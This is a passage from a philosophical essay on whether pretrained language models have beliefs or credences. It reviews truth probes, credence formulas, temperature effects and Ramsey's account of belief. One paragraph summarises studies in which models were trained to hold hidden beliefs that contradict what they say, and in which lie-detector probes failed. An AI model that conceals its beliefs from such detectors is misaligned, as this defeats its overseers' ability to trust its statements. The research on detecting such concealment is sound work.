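Their best reply is probably one they suggest in discussing consistency, that people learn from the world while models learn from text. Someone who wrongly believes that a river is shallow gets wet, even if the whole village agrees with them, whereas a model isn't penalized for sharing the mistakes of the writers it predicts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers a different contrast, that mutations are random while training always moves the weights towards a lower loss, and dismisses it as irrelevant to what states represent. That seems right, but the contrast between learning from the world and learning from text concerns whether the truth affects success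 once we hold fixed what everyone thinks.

This reply doesn't work equally well for all human beliefs. Few people have checked where the Polish government sits, and most could hold a popular misconception about it for life without any practical harm. Yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about Poland. We could say that they acquired a general capacity for belief by dealing with rivers and similar things, then extended it to capitals. A pretrained model has no such starting point. The evolution parallel therefore refutes the general principle that a state can have truth as its standard only if the process that shaped it rewarded truth directly. But it doesn't establish that a pretrained model's states have that standard.

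### Conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein avoid the question of what states are supposed to do. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they ask whether a model marks sentences internally as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to output. They propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
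- **Coherence:** the marks are consistent when we negate, combine or reword sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the model marks truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the marks, in the way that an agent relies on beliefs, to work out its output.

Experiments show why one requirement isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones quite well. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Another research group looked for consistency instead of accuracy, but that is also too weak, because a pattern that tracks what most Westerners believe can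 be as consistent as one that tracks truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern for truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which suggests that it isn't uniform.

The same alternative, what most people believe, makes it hard to use these requirements to choose between the corpus-directed and world-directed readings. Herrmann and Levinstein can test accuracy only on settled, uncontroversial facts, and they recognise that truth coincides there with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. They hope the use requirement will help, because a model that moves from false beliefs to true ones should generally get better at its tasks, "whatever they may be". But a pretrained model's task is predicting text, and after the move to Kraków the true state predicts text far worse than the Warsaw state does. A state about the facts therefore meets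 the use requirement only where most writers are right, while a state about the writers meets it even where most are wrong.

Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any model meets all four requirements, and if none does, they think it wouldn't be very helpful to attribute beliefs to language models. Recent results are mixed. Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that beliefs inferred from a model's behaviour generally predict its outputs better in more capable models. But in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight truth-detecting probes tested in the paper failed, particularly when comparing right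 and wrong answers from the same character.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Detectors that had worked on models told to lie did much worse on these models, and Cooney concludes that current methods can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. All of these studies concern models that act on instructions, so they are at best indirect evidence about a bare pretrained model.

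### Degrees of belief

A pretrained model produces probabilities for tokens, and it is tempting to treat these as degrees of belief, or credences. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to do this. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and do the same for all the ways of disagreeing. Then

credence in *p* = agreement / (agreement + disagreement)

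If the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "yes" and similar answers and 0.10 to "no" and similar answers, its credence in *p* is 0.75. The formula leaves out the other 0.60, which goes to replies that avoid the question.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject a nearly identical rule. Some of the ignored replies, such as "probably" or "unlikely", express an attitude to *p*. If 0.40 of the remaining 0.60 went to "unlikely", the formula would still give a credence of 0.75, even though the model's most probable answer would be that *p* is unlikely. Hofweber and colleagues leave out phrases like "I am certain" so they can ask separately whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves open how to treat "unlikely". Keeling and Street also point out that rewording a question changes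 the probabilities, and we have no basis for deciding which wording gives the real credence.

A further problem with inferring credences from how often a model gives the same answer is that the frequency depends on "temperature", a setting that users can change to make sampling more or less predictable. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 and "no" 0.25 at the normal temperature of 1, it gives "yes" 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.63 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street suggest that we could privilege the temperature used in training, usually 1, but they still see no positive reason to think that the frequencies reveal credences. They think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They argue that even a probe that detects truth better than chance doesn't settle the matter, because a model with *desires* that happened to line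 up with the truth would give the same result.

A more basic difficulty is that a pretrained model's probability of "yes" is a prediction about how a text continues. Suppose people who answer questions online tend to agree with whoever is asking. Then 60% of replies to "Is it safe to reheat rice?" might be "yes", and so might 60% of replies to "Is it unsafe to reheat rice?" By the formula, a model that predicts both percentages correctly has a credence of 0.6 that reheating rice is safe and 0.6 that it isn't.

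If the model aimed at the truth, this would be a mistake whatever the facts about rice. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. One of the two statements is true and the other false, so the model's score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50, which is better whichever statement is true. The philosopher James Joyce proved a similar result in 1998 for any credences that break the laws of probability. But changing both predictions to 0.5 would make the model worse at predicting the replies, raising its average loss from 0.673 to 0.693.

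Hofweber and colleagues think that rules of consistency don't apply to pretrained models, because the corpus contradicts itself and a model that learns it well should be inconsistent too. But the model looks inconsistent only if we treat its predictions about replies as opinions about rice. On the corpus-directed reading, its predictions are consistent, because "most replies to the first question are yes" and "most replies to the second question are yes" can both be true.

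### Beliefs in words and beliefs about words

Ramsey applied his formula to the chicken and not to beliefs that people express in words, so it seems to exclude a system that handles only words. If so, the formula supports neither reading of a pretrained model's states, and we would have to use Ramsey's other account, on which a belief consists of connected names with a feeling of belief attached.

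A pretrained model might have something like the connected names in Ramsey's account of beliefs in words. It is harder to find anything that plays the role of the feeling, which distinguishes believing something from merely having it in mind. A high next-token probability can't play that role, because a model can give the next word as high a probability in a sentence about Frodo as in one about the Moon landing. A state that marked some sentences as true, of the kind Herrmann and Levinstein look for, would be a better candidate. Ramsey's account therefore leads to nearly the same gap that Hofweber and colleagues find when they compare belief with imagining.

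But a pretrained model can handle words without having beliefs in words. It reacts to tokens as a chicken reacts to caterpillars, so on this reading Ramsey's restriction doesn't exclude the model, and the formula for the chicken applies to it directly. The model's states are then most naturally about the text, though they could also be about something else, since the chicken's state is about poison, which it detects only through the illness that follows.
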